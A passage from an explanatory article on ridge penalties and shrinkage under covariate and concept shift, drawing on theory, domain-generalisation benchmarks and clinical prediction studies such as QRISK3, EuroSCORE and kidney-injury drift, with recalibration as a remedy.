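Multiplying by σ²/m turns this into ridge regression with λ = φ/SNR. This rule has the lowest expected squared error for every possible case, so the same λ is best under any covariate shift. A modeller could then tune λ on the old population and use it in the new one. Patil and colleagues point this out but consider the assumption about the coefficients unrealistic.

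When the true coefficients are fixed, the best penalty can depend on the change:

- **Covariate shift with more cases than inputs.** The best λ is never negative.
- **Covariate shift with more inputs than cases.** The best λ can be negative if the new cases vary most along the combination of inputs that determines the outcome.
- **Concept shift.** The best λ can be negative even with more cases than inputs. With negligible noise and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, this happens if every coefficient doubles, for example.

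For the covariate-shift case, suppose that the training inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The error formula of Patil and colleagues then implies a negative best penalty when

variance of Σβⱼxⱼ in the new population > average input variance there × (signal + (φ/(φ − 1))³ × σ²)

With twice as many inputs as cases, a signal of 1 and an average input variance of 1, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1 + 8σ². If the variance of Σβⱼxⱼ doubles from 1 to 2 in the new population, the best penalty is negative when σ² is 0.01, because 2 is above the threshold of 1.08. When σ² is 1, the best penalty is positive, because the threshold rises to 9.

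A negative penalty can help because it cancels part of the implicit penalty in a model with more inputs than cases, but it also increases variance.

Noise has a similar effect in the one-coefficient example. If the unpenalised estimate has a sampling variance of v, the best λ becomes (β² + v)/(ββ′) − 1. With β = 1 and v = 0.25, the best λ is 0.25 if the population is unchanged, zero if the coefficient rises to 1.25, and negative only if it rises further. If the relation strengthens modestly, the best penalty is therefore smaller than the one cross-validation would choose, but not necessarily negative.

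Patil and colleagues found that the best ridge penalty, λ, can be negative in practice. When they used ridge to predict the value of handwritten digits, the best λ was 1.03 with every digit in the test set. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the 4s, to 0 when they also removed the 3s, and to −0.48 when they removed the 2s as well. They note that most software searches only positive values of λ.

### How the size of the change matters

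In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) fitted ridge regressions to 50 noise-free cases from a linear relation. They then simulated a growing concept shift by rotating the vector of true coefficients away from its original direction. The error peaked at a rotation of about 180°, where every coefficient had changed sign. As they raised the penalty strength λ from 0 to 2, rotation increased the error less. When λ was above about 4, the model fitted both the original and the shifted population badly.

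Suppose that data are plentiful, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the true coefficient vector has length 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies each coefficient by k = 1/(1 + λ). If the true vector then rotates by an angle θ, the squared error is 1 + k² − 2k cos θ.

| λ | No rotation | 30° | 60° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
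| 2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rise in error is 2k(1 − cos θ), so a larger penalty always reduces the rise, but it does not always reduce the error itself. At 30° the rule without a penalty has the lowest error in the table, although its error has risen the most. At 60° the best λ is 1, and from 90° onwards the best rule ignores the inputs.

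### When more data increases the error

Patil and colleagues also prove that, at the best λ, the error in the new population never increases as the number of training cases per input grows. This holds for any covariate or concept shift in their setting, provided λ can be negative. But the best λ is the one that someone who knew the new population would choose, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it. The error may also remain high however much data the modeller collects.

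The guarantee disappears if the modeller tunes λ for the old population. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analyse ridge regression with λ = φ/SNR. They describe the shift by κ, the length of the new coefficient vector relative to the old one, and θ, the angle between them. For uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and with error measured relative to the signal, the two extremes are:

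- With no data, ridge predicts zero for every case, and the error is κ².
- With unlimited data, λ falls to zero, the rule reproduces the old coefficients, and the error is 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ².

Data reduce the error only if κ cos θ is above 1/2. If every coefficient falls to 0.8 of its old value, unlimited data reduce the error from 0.64 to 0.04. If every coefficient falls to 0.3 of its old value, unlimited data increase the error from 0.09 to 0.49. This is consistent with the theorem of Patil and colleagues, because a modeller who foresaw the second change would set λ to 2.3 and have no error.

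If the coefficients keep their overall size but change direction, more data does harm when they rotate by more than 60°. If some inputs lose all their predictive power and the rest keep theirs, more data does harm when the lost inputs carried more than half of the signal. The amount of noise affects how quickly the error changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

When the inputs have unequal variances, the error can switch between falling and rising as data accumulate. Ridge learns the effects of high-variance inputs first. If only the low-variance inputs change strongly enough, the error falls at first and then rises as the model learns relations that no longer hold. This resembles Hand's account of fragile details. If only the high-variance inputs change, the error can rise first and fall later, so the modeller may need a lot of data before any of it helps.

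Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in small transformers trained to infer a linear relation from examples in the input. When they changed the relation strongly for the final question, more examples made the answers worse. They also trained classifiers on images of digits and clothing, then shuffled the low-variance patterns among the test images so that these patterns no longer matched the labels. When few informative patterns remained, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

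### How precisely small samples determine the penalty

Cross-validation is used to find the best λ for the old population, but with little data it may fail to do even that. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) measured the uncertainty in a model that predicts patients' blood pressure a year ahead from seven inputs. They used a simple form of shrinkage that multiplies every coefficient by the same factor S, and estimated S on 1,000 random resamples of the patients.

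| Patients | Mean estimate of S | Range of the middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |

For uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, S corresponds to 1/(1 + λ), so a value above 1 amounts to a negative penalty. Even with 262 patients, the data were compatible with shrinking the coefficients by almost a quarter or enlarging them by almost a fifth.

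The choice of penalty strength affects individual patients. With 262 patients, the predictions at the two ends of the range differed by more than 10 mmHg for only seven people. With 50 patients, they differed by that much for ten people, and by more than 15 mmHg for three of them.

Riley and colleagues then simulated 500 datasets at each of ten sample sizes, from 100 to 1,000 cases, with five useful inputs and 15 that were mostly noise. They chose λ for ridge, the lasso and the elastic net by five-fold cross-validation and tested each model on 5,000 new cases from the same population. One of their measures was the calibration slope, which is 1 if predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. In the smallest samples, slopes ranged from about 0 to 5 for some methods. In large samples, most slopes were between roughly 0.8 and 1.2.

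Riley and colleagues accept that penalties improve predictions on average, but object that they are least reliable in small samples, where modellers need them most. They recommend collecting enough data for S to be at least 0.9. For ridge, they also found that λ varied less when they repeated cross-validation on 200 resamples and took the median. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) proposes another remedy, adding a term to the validation score that penalises models that are sensitive to the data.

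These remedies reduce chance variation, but even a precisely estimated λ is still the one for past patients.

### Using unlabelled cases from the new population

A modeller who can see the inputs of new cases, but not yet their outcomes, can correct cross-validation for covariate shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the standard correction, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. It uses importance weighting, which multiplies the error on each held-out case by q(x)/p(x), the density of its inputs in the new population divided by their density in the training population.

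Suppose that young borrowers make up 20% of a lender's past applicants and 60% of its new ones. Their errors get a weight of 3, and those of older borrowers get a weight of 0.5. Two penalties give these invented error rates:

| Penalty | Young | Older | Ordinary average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 10% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Strong | 20% | 14% | 15.2% | 17.6% |

Ordinary cross-validation would choose the weak penalty, whereas the weighted version would choose the strong one, which is better for the new applicants. But if young borrowers were very rare in the old data, a few of them would dominate the weighted average and make the choice unreliable.

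*SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses this kind of weighting to set λ because the new population has no labels. It notes that the method assumes p(y | x) stays the same, so the weighting can't correct for concept shift.

*Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) estimates how each candidate setting would affect the expected loss on the unlabelled cases. In a test where the new population contained only some of the old classes, this approach found better settings than Bayesian optimisation, a common search method.

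### Choosing settings without seeing the new population

Often the modeller has no cases at all from the new population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing settings is then a learning problem in its own right, at least as hard as fitting the model. It needs an assumption about how the new population relates to the old ones. They compare three procedures for data from several domains, such as hospitals or styles of picture:

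- **A random split** holds out some cases from every domain and pools them. It assumes that the new population resembles the old mixture.
- **Leaving out a domain** trains on all the domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. It assumes that old and new domains are draws from a common distribution of domains.
- **An oracle** chooses the settings on labelled cases from the new population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard this as a valid benchmark, and they limited it to 20 attempts per method.

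"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare nine training methods, including Group DRO and IRM, on seven image datasets. The study tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training, tuned as carefully as the specialised methods, matched or exceeded the best published results. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy in unseen domains averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method.

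Part of that gain comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz using a larger network than most earlier researchers. But they also found that many researchers didn't explain how they had chosen their settings, so some may have tuned on the test data. A new penalty could then seem better because of how it was tuned.

Later researchers identified problems with random splits. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved versions of a network with high accuracy on held-out cases from the old domains often did badly in the new one. It attributes this to unstable features, which predict the label as well in the held-out cases as in the training cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing a model by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing it by worst-group accuracy. Measuring worst-group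 accuracy requires group labels.

### Holding out a site or a later period

Holding out a whole site or a later period at least tests the model on a change that really happened. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends leaving out one domain at a time to decide how much protection a model needs, because the right amount is hard to know in advance.

The λ that a modeller finds depends on what they hold out. Suppose a lender has plenty of data from three years, in which the coefficient of one input was 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8:

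- A random split gives λ = 0, because the training and held-out cases have the same average coefficient of 1.0.
- Fitting the first two years and testing on the third gives λ = 0.38, because a coefficient of 1.1 has to shrink to 0.8.
- Leaving out each year in turn, as one would with sites, gives λ = 0.02, because the held-out coefficient is sometimes higher than the average of the others and sometimes lower.

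Holding out the latest year assumes that the next change will resemble the last one. If the decline continues and the next coefficient is 0.6, the lender should use the second method. Refitting to all three years with λ = 0.38 gives a coefficient of 0.73 and an error of about 0.02, compared with 0.16 without a penalty. If the coefficient instead returns to 1.2, the penalty raises the error from 0.04 to 0.22.

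Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether leaving out whole domains leads to better settings than a random split. Each task had 64 combinations of six settings, including weight decay and dropout. Zaveri used two image datasets to develop a selection rule:

1. Keep the 16 combinations that do best on a random split.
2. For each of them, leave out one old domain at a time and record the accuracy on it.
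3. Choose the combination with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.

Zaveri then applied the rule, unchanged, to 14 unseen domains from two other datasets, one of wildlife photographs and one of car interiors. With the two datasets weighted equally, the rule beat the random split by 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). It did better in five domains and worse in nine, including a gain of 2.7 points at one camera site and a loss of 4.3 in one model of car.

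An earlier experiment by Zaveri used a score that combined average accuracy with accuracy in the worst old domain. Using this score reduced accuracy in new domains by 0.34 points on product reviews and made no clear difference on PACS. It also required three times as many training runs as a random split.

The interval in the main test is wide enough to include both a useful gain and a real loss. Zaveri trained each network for only 200 steps and varied weight decay together with five other settings, so a study that varied only weight decay might give a different result.

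## What comparisons on real changed populations show

Comparisons of simple and complex models on hospital records and other real data don't support choosing a simpler model as a rule of thumb when a modeller can't work out the right penalty in advance. The complex models were usually at least as accurate as the simple ones in the new population, even where their accuracy had fallen more. In medicine, much of the decline in performance came from changes in how often the outcome occurs, which no penalty can correct.

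### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A risk model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong risks. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, also called the AUC or c-statistic. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

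Calibration concerns the risks themselves. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a risk of 20% will have the outcome. *Perioperative risk scores* separates two ways in which calibration can fail:

- **The overall level is wrong.** The average predicted risk is higher or lower than the event rate, the share of patients who have the outcome.
- **The spread is wrong.** The predictions are too extreme, which gives a calibration slope below 1, or too cautious, which gives a slope above 1.

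To find the slope, an analyst fits a logistic regression to the new patients' data, using the old model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the only input. The slope is the coefficient of that input.

A penalty affects the spread. It is a sensible remedy for a slope below 1, but it makes a slope above 1 worse. It leaves the overall level alone, because modellers normally exempt the intercept, the constant term in the formula, from the penalty. At the best intercept, the derivative of the training error with respect to it is zero, and for logistic regression this means that

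average predicted risk on the training data = event rate in the training data

The equation holds at every penalty strength λ. If the event rate later falls while the mix of patients stays the same, the penalised and unpenalised models overestimate the average risk by equal amounts.

### Baseline risk and the effects of predictors

*Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) examined which parts of a logistic regression vary between hospitals and years. It used data on 14,857 patients admitted with heart failure to 90 Ontario hospitals in 1999–2001 and 2004–2005. The model uses 11 predictors, including age, blood pressure and dementia, to predict death within a year.

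Baseline risk, the risk of death for a fixed reference patient, varied between about 17% and 29% in 95% of hospitals, and the odds of death were 11% lower in the second period. The effects of the predictors were steadier, with ten of the 11 showing no significant change over time. The exception was liver cirrhosis, which roughly tripled the odds of death in the first period but hardly raised them in the second (p = 0.03). This may be chance, since 11 independent tests have a 43% probability of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when nothing has changed.

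Austin and colleagues also estimated, for each hospital, a single factor that scales all the effects, which was between 0.76 and 1.26 for 95% of hospitals. They consider the variation in effects minimal, though they warn that their tests may have had little power to detect it. Shrinking the coefficients by about a quarter would have helped at a hospital with a factor of 0.76, while a hospital with a factor of 1.26 would have needed them enlarged by about a quarter. Because the factors centre on roughly 1, these data give no reason to shrink the coefficients for hospitals in general.

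The intercept was the least stable part of the model, although it is the simplest part and the only one that remains when the penalty is unlimited. This counts against the view that simple patterns last longest.

The spread of baseline risks that Austin and colleagues found can illustrate what shrinkage would do. Suppose the training population has equal numbers of three kinds of patient, with log-odds of −2.25, −1.25 and −0.25. The new hospital is at the low end of the spread, so every patient's log-odds are 0.35 lower there.

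| Patient | True risk in the new hospital | Unpenalised model | Penalty that halves the coefficients | Unpenalised model, corrected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| Reference | 17% | 22% | 24% | 17% |
| High risk | 35% | 44% | 35% | 35% |
| Average | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% |

The penalty happens to correct the predictions for high-risk patients, but it makes the others worse and leaves the average prediction unchanged. Lowering the intercept by 0.35 corrects every prediction.

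*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after cardiac surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. Since the formula was fixed, the rise means that surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors. A rule that predicted the initial death rate of 4.1% for everyone would have been closer to the final death rate, but it couldn't have distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

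### Veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tested whether the type of model affects how calibration changes over time. They fitted seven regression and machine learning models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to fit the models, then followed the models until 2012.

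All seven models could still rank patients by risk, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. The rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the mix of patients had stayed the same, a logistic regression fitted at the old rate would have overestimated the average risk by about a quarter, whatever its penalty. But the patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

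*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that the random forest and the neural network drifted less than the regressions. The models' calibration also diverged when the relations between predictors and kidney injury changed. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) compared models that predicted death within 30 days of admission. It found that a logistic regression with a ridge penalty drifted about as little as the random forest, and that both drifted less than the other regressions, while the neural network's calibration stayed stable.

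The mortality result is good evidence for penalties because it compares ridge with other regressions at the same hospitals over several later years. Davis links ridge's advantage to changes in the mix of patients, where we would expect it from the theory of bounded changes. However, the thesis reports no similar exception for ridge in the kidney models. The two flexible methods did well in both comparisons, possibly because a model too simple for the true relation can go wrong under covariate shift, as the straight line fitted to a curve did. These results therefore favour adding a penalty to a regression but count against choosing a regression for its simplicity. Davis concludes that regressions need more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models do.

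### Cardiovascular risk in England

In a comparison of cardiovascular models, the complex one lost the most accuracy and still finished first. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. They compared three kinds of model:

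- **Established risk models**, including QRISK3, which combine a short list of predictors chosen by experts. All three are Cox models, a type of regression for the time until an event.
- **Random forests** given the same predictors as the established models.
- **BEHRT**, a transformer, which is the kind of neural network behind language models. It reads a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in chronological order, using more than 6,000 different codes.

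Li and colleagues then held out three regions in the north of England, which had 23% of the patients. They trained the models on the rest of the country and tested them on those three regions. The "random split" column gives the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation.

| Outcome | Model | Random split | New regions | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | BEHRT | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.044 |
| Heart failure | QRISK3 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.012 |
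| Heart failure | Forest, QRISK3 predictors | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.014 |
| Stroke | BEHRT | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.025 |
| Stroke | QRISK3 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.009 |
| Stroke | Forest, QRISK3 predictors | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.011 |
| Coronary disease | BEHRT | 0.951 | 0.929 | 0.022 |
| Coronary disease | QRISK3 | 0.838 | 0.830 | 0.008 |
| Coronary disease | Forest, QRISK3 predictors | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.010 |

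QRISK3's AUROC declined less than BEHRT's for all three diseases, but BEHRT's was still higher in the new regions, so the choice of model depends on which measure a researcher uses. For heart failure, BEHRT's lead over QRISK3 more than halved, from 0.059 to 0.026. This resembles the shrinking lead of the decision tree in Hand's bank-loan data. If both models' losses grew in proportion, their AUROCs for heart failure would be equal once the losses were about 1.8 times as large. The losses would have to be about five times as large for stroke and about eight times as large for coronary disease.

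BEHRT has far more inputs than QRISK3 and a more complex structure, so the gap between them can't be attributed to complexity alone. The forest and QRISK3 are easier to compare because they use the same predictors. The forest performed slightly better in the old population. In the new regions its performance fell by 0.002 more than QRISK3's on each disease, which left it level for heart failure and slightly ahead for the other two. The simpler model therefore performed only slightly worse overall, but it was no better in the new regions.

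The researchers also trained the models on patients from 2000 and earlier and tested them on patients from each year up to 2010. Every model ranked patients less well as the test year moved further from 2000, and BEHRT and the forests declined more than the established models. BEHRT still performed best overall and had the best calibration, followed by QRISK3.

Some features of the study favour BEHRT. Li and colleagues had developed it, so they had more reason to make it perform well than its rivals. The changes were also fairly mild. The new regions belonged to the same national health service, and the distributions of most predictors barely changed in the comparison over time. Complex models may not perform as well when the population changes more severely.

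### Penalties in a later year

In *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three penalties on a later population, using models that predicted which new residents of care homes in Taiwan would die within six months. They trained the models on 23,901 residents admitted in 2020–2023, of whom 22.1% died, and tested them on 6,216 admitted in 2024, of whom 28.7% died.

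The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better.

| Model | AUROC, 2020–2023 | AUROC, 2024 | Brier, 2020–2023 | Brier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and random forest combined | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
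| Standard logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression with ridge, lasso or elastic net | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Boosted trees are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The tree-based models did better in both periods, and adding any of the three penalties to standard logistic regression left its rounded scores unchanged. With so many residents and a modest number of predictors, there was probably little overfitting for a penalty to remove.

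The Brier scores rose slightly for every model, but they can rise without the models getting worse, because a death rate closer to 50% makes individual outcomes harder to predict. Predicting the average risk for everybody would give a Brier score of 0.17 in the first period and at least 0.20 in 2024, so the models' advantage over that simple rule grew.

The combined model's average prediction in 2024 was about 25%. Changes in the residents' characteristics let it predict roughly half of the rise in deaths. Its calibration slope was 1.27, so its predictions were already too close together. Further shrinkage would have made the slope worse without closing the gap between the average prediction and the actual death rate.

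Part of the rise may come from how Tsai and colleagues selected the residents. They left out people who had moved away and whose fate was unknown, but counted everyone who died in a home. After these and other exclusions, they kept 41% of the earlier admissions and only 30% of those in 2024. If more residents moved away in 2024, excluding them would have raised the measured death rate even if actual mortality hadn't risen. The team also proposed the combined model themselves, although it beat ordinary boosted trees by only 0.004 in AUROC.

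### Overconfident complex models

The best clinical argument for simple models is that complex ones sometimes make predictions that are too extreme. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, concludes that logistic regression and Cox models often stay calibrated under drift. In a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues, logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The difference is real but modest. If a predicted risk of 50% is accurate, a slope of 0.9 means that patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 78%.

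A second study in the review, of models that distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults, points the other way. *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* reports calibration slopes on an external dataset of 0.979 for boosted trees, 0.995 for a neural network and 0.903 for logistic regression, the furthest of the three from 1. The random forest's slope was 1.412, and a slope above 1 means that the predictions were too cautious. The review attributes this slope to overfitting, but overfitting usually makes predictions too extreme.

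The recent paper *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At a new centre its AUC was still close to 0.90, but it predicted about 63% more cases than occurred. Its calibration slope was 0.304, which means the differences between patients' predicted log-odds were more than three times as large as they should have been.

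Shrinkage would have helped at that centre. But a low slope measured only on new patients could come from overfitting or from a change in population. If held-out patients from the old centre gave a similarly low slope, the forest was already overconfident there, and the developers could have found this out before sending it anywhere else. They could then have shrunk the forest's predictions without replacing it with a simpler model, as Friedman's side of the argument with Hand would suggest.

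### Benchmarks of tabular data

Comparisons outside medicine cover more kinds of change but provide less evidence about very simple models. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 prediction tasks, each with a training population and a new one. They compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks designed for tables, Group DRO and IRM. For six of the tasks, the table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best tuned model from two popular kinds of boosted tree.

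| Outcome | What separates the populations | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity credit line | Estimated level of risk | −22.6 |
| Patient dies in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| Child has a high level of lead in the blood | Household poverty | −5.1 |
| Person votes in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
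| Employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

Across the 15 tasks, models that were more accurate in the old population also tended to be more accurate in the new one, as Miller had found for images and text. No method in TableShift consistently beat the standard boosted trees and plain neural networks. Some methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy between populations, but they started from lower accuracy in the old population.

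Accuracy in the old population and the change in outcome frequency together accounted for 99% of the variation in new-population accuracy. Some of this is arithmetic. For example, if a classifier is right about 90% of people without the outcome and 60% of people with it, its overall accuracy falls from 87% to 78% when the outcome rises from 10% of people to 40%, even though its accuracy within each group is unchanged.

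The comparison doesn't show whether linear models do better, because Gardner and colleagues included none. They also chose only tasks on which well-tuned standard models, most of them boosted trees, lost a significant amount of accuracy. That suits a collection of difficult tests, but it excludes cases in which complex models transferred well. There is more direct evidence on dropping inputs. Nastl and Hardt found that keeping only the causal inputs did not improve accuracy in new populations.

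Since then, tabular foundation models have become strong competitors. Developers pretrain a large network on many tables. The network then takes a new training set as context and predicts new cases without further changes to its weights. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), such models now often outperform boosted trees on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

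In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks: credit lines, childhood lead and voting. They report that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the kind of change, and that models with a higher AUROC in the old population generally also had a higher AUROC in the new one. On credit lines, however, TabICL and TabICLv2 did best in the new population despite only moderate scores in the old one, where all nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

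As with the cardiovascular models, ranking by error in the new population gives a different order from ranking by the rise in error. The models that the researchers class as pretrained on real tables had a slightly higher typical AUROC in new populations than those pretrained on synthetic tables, but their AUROC fell by more on average (about 0.019, compared with 0.012). The grouping is doubtful, because the paper describes one of the "real" models, TabFM, as trained on synthetic data. The averages also cover different tasks, since two models needed too many resources to run on the voting data.

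The choice of measure changes which population shift looks worst. In TableShift, boosted trees lost far more accuracy on the credit lines than on childhood lead. The foundation models tested by Loza and colleagues lost more AUROC on childhood lead. The models differ, but we would expect this reversal if much of the loss on the credit lines came from a change in outcome frequency. AUROC compares people who have the outcome with people who don't, so a change only in the proportions of the two groups doesn't affect it. Loza and colleagues call a change in outcome frequency the most important kind for foundation models, but their AUROC results don't support that. They included no linear models or boosted trees, so their study doesn't show whether simpler models would have done better.

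### Recalibration and refitting

Developers who have outcomes from the new population can correct a model directly. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* compares three ways of doing this for a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery, with a group of Chinese patients as the new population.

| Update | Numbers re-estimated | Intercept | Coefficients | AUC |
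|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.47 | original | 0.694 |
| Intercept only | 1 | −3.12 | original | 0.695 |
| Intercept and one common factor | 2 | −3.41 | all multiplied by about 1.34 | 0.695 |
| Full refit | 9 | −1.91 | each re-estimated | 0.703 |

The original model was poorly calibrated, and all three updates corrected this adequately. Changing the intercept alone was enough, and it cut every patient's predicted odds of complications by almost half. The second update multiplied the coefficients by a common factor, and the best factor enlarged them by about a third. A stronger penalty in the original model would have shrunk the coefficients, moving them in the wrong direction.

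The full refit ranked patients slightly better, but some of its changes look implausible. The coefficient for open-chest surgery went from +0.50 to −0.92, and the one for chronic kidney disease grew tenfold. These changes may reflect real differences between the populations or chance in a limited sample. A modeller could limit them by penalising departures from the original coefficients, as developers do when they fine-tune a pretrained network.

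The common factor in the second update is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 shrinks the log-odds much as a penalty would, but the modeller measures how much shrinkage is needed on the new population instead of guessing it beforehand. A slope above 1 spreads the log-odds further apart, which ordinary penalties can't do.

Correcting the intercept doesn't take many patients. With 1,000 recent patients, of whom a fifth had the outcome, the standard error of the intercept would be about 0.08 on the log-odds scale. The standard deviation of baseline log-odds across the Ontario hospitals was 0.18, so a hospital with that many recent patients could detect a large departure from the average.

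When Li and colleagues retrained each of the cardiovascular models every year, its AUROC stayed within 2% from one year to the next. For heart failure in the new regions, choosing QRISK3 instead of BEHRT would have reduced the decline in AUROC by 0.032 but lowered the AUROC itself by 0.026. Refitting lets the developer keep the more accurate model.

Refitting did little for calibration, however. The researchers explain that refitting can correct a changed relation between predictors and outcome, but not a changed outcome frequency. Delay probably matters too, because a model that predicts events within five years can learn only from patients whose five years are over. The model tested in 2005 had therefore learned its baseline risk from patients seen before 2000. Hand's bank faced the same problem with its 24-month loans. If only the outcome frequency has changed, a developer who obtains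 the new frequency from another source can correct for it without waiting.

Other evidence also favours updating, though researchers disagree about how much of a model to update and how often:

- *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites a comparison of updating methods by Siregar and colleagues, in which many of them brought similar improvements. It adds that using a model can itself change the population, because doctors act on the predictions.
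- *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* notes that QRISK's developers now update it every year. It also cites nine real examples in which a new way of measuring a predictor upset a model's calibration.
- Davis and colleagues advise developers to respond to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on a fixed timetable.
- *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, describes a random forest with 20 variables that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there. The review concludes that models with few variables and local recalibration matter more than a complex design. The benefit of refitting comes from a direct comparison, but the claim about few variables comes from setting different studies side by side.
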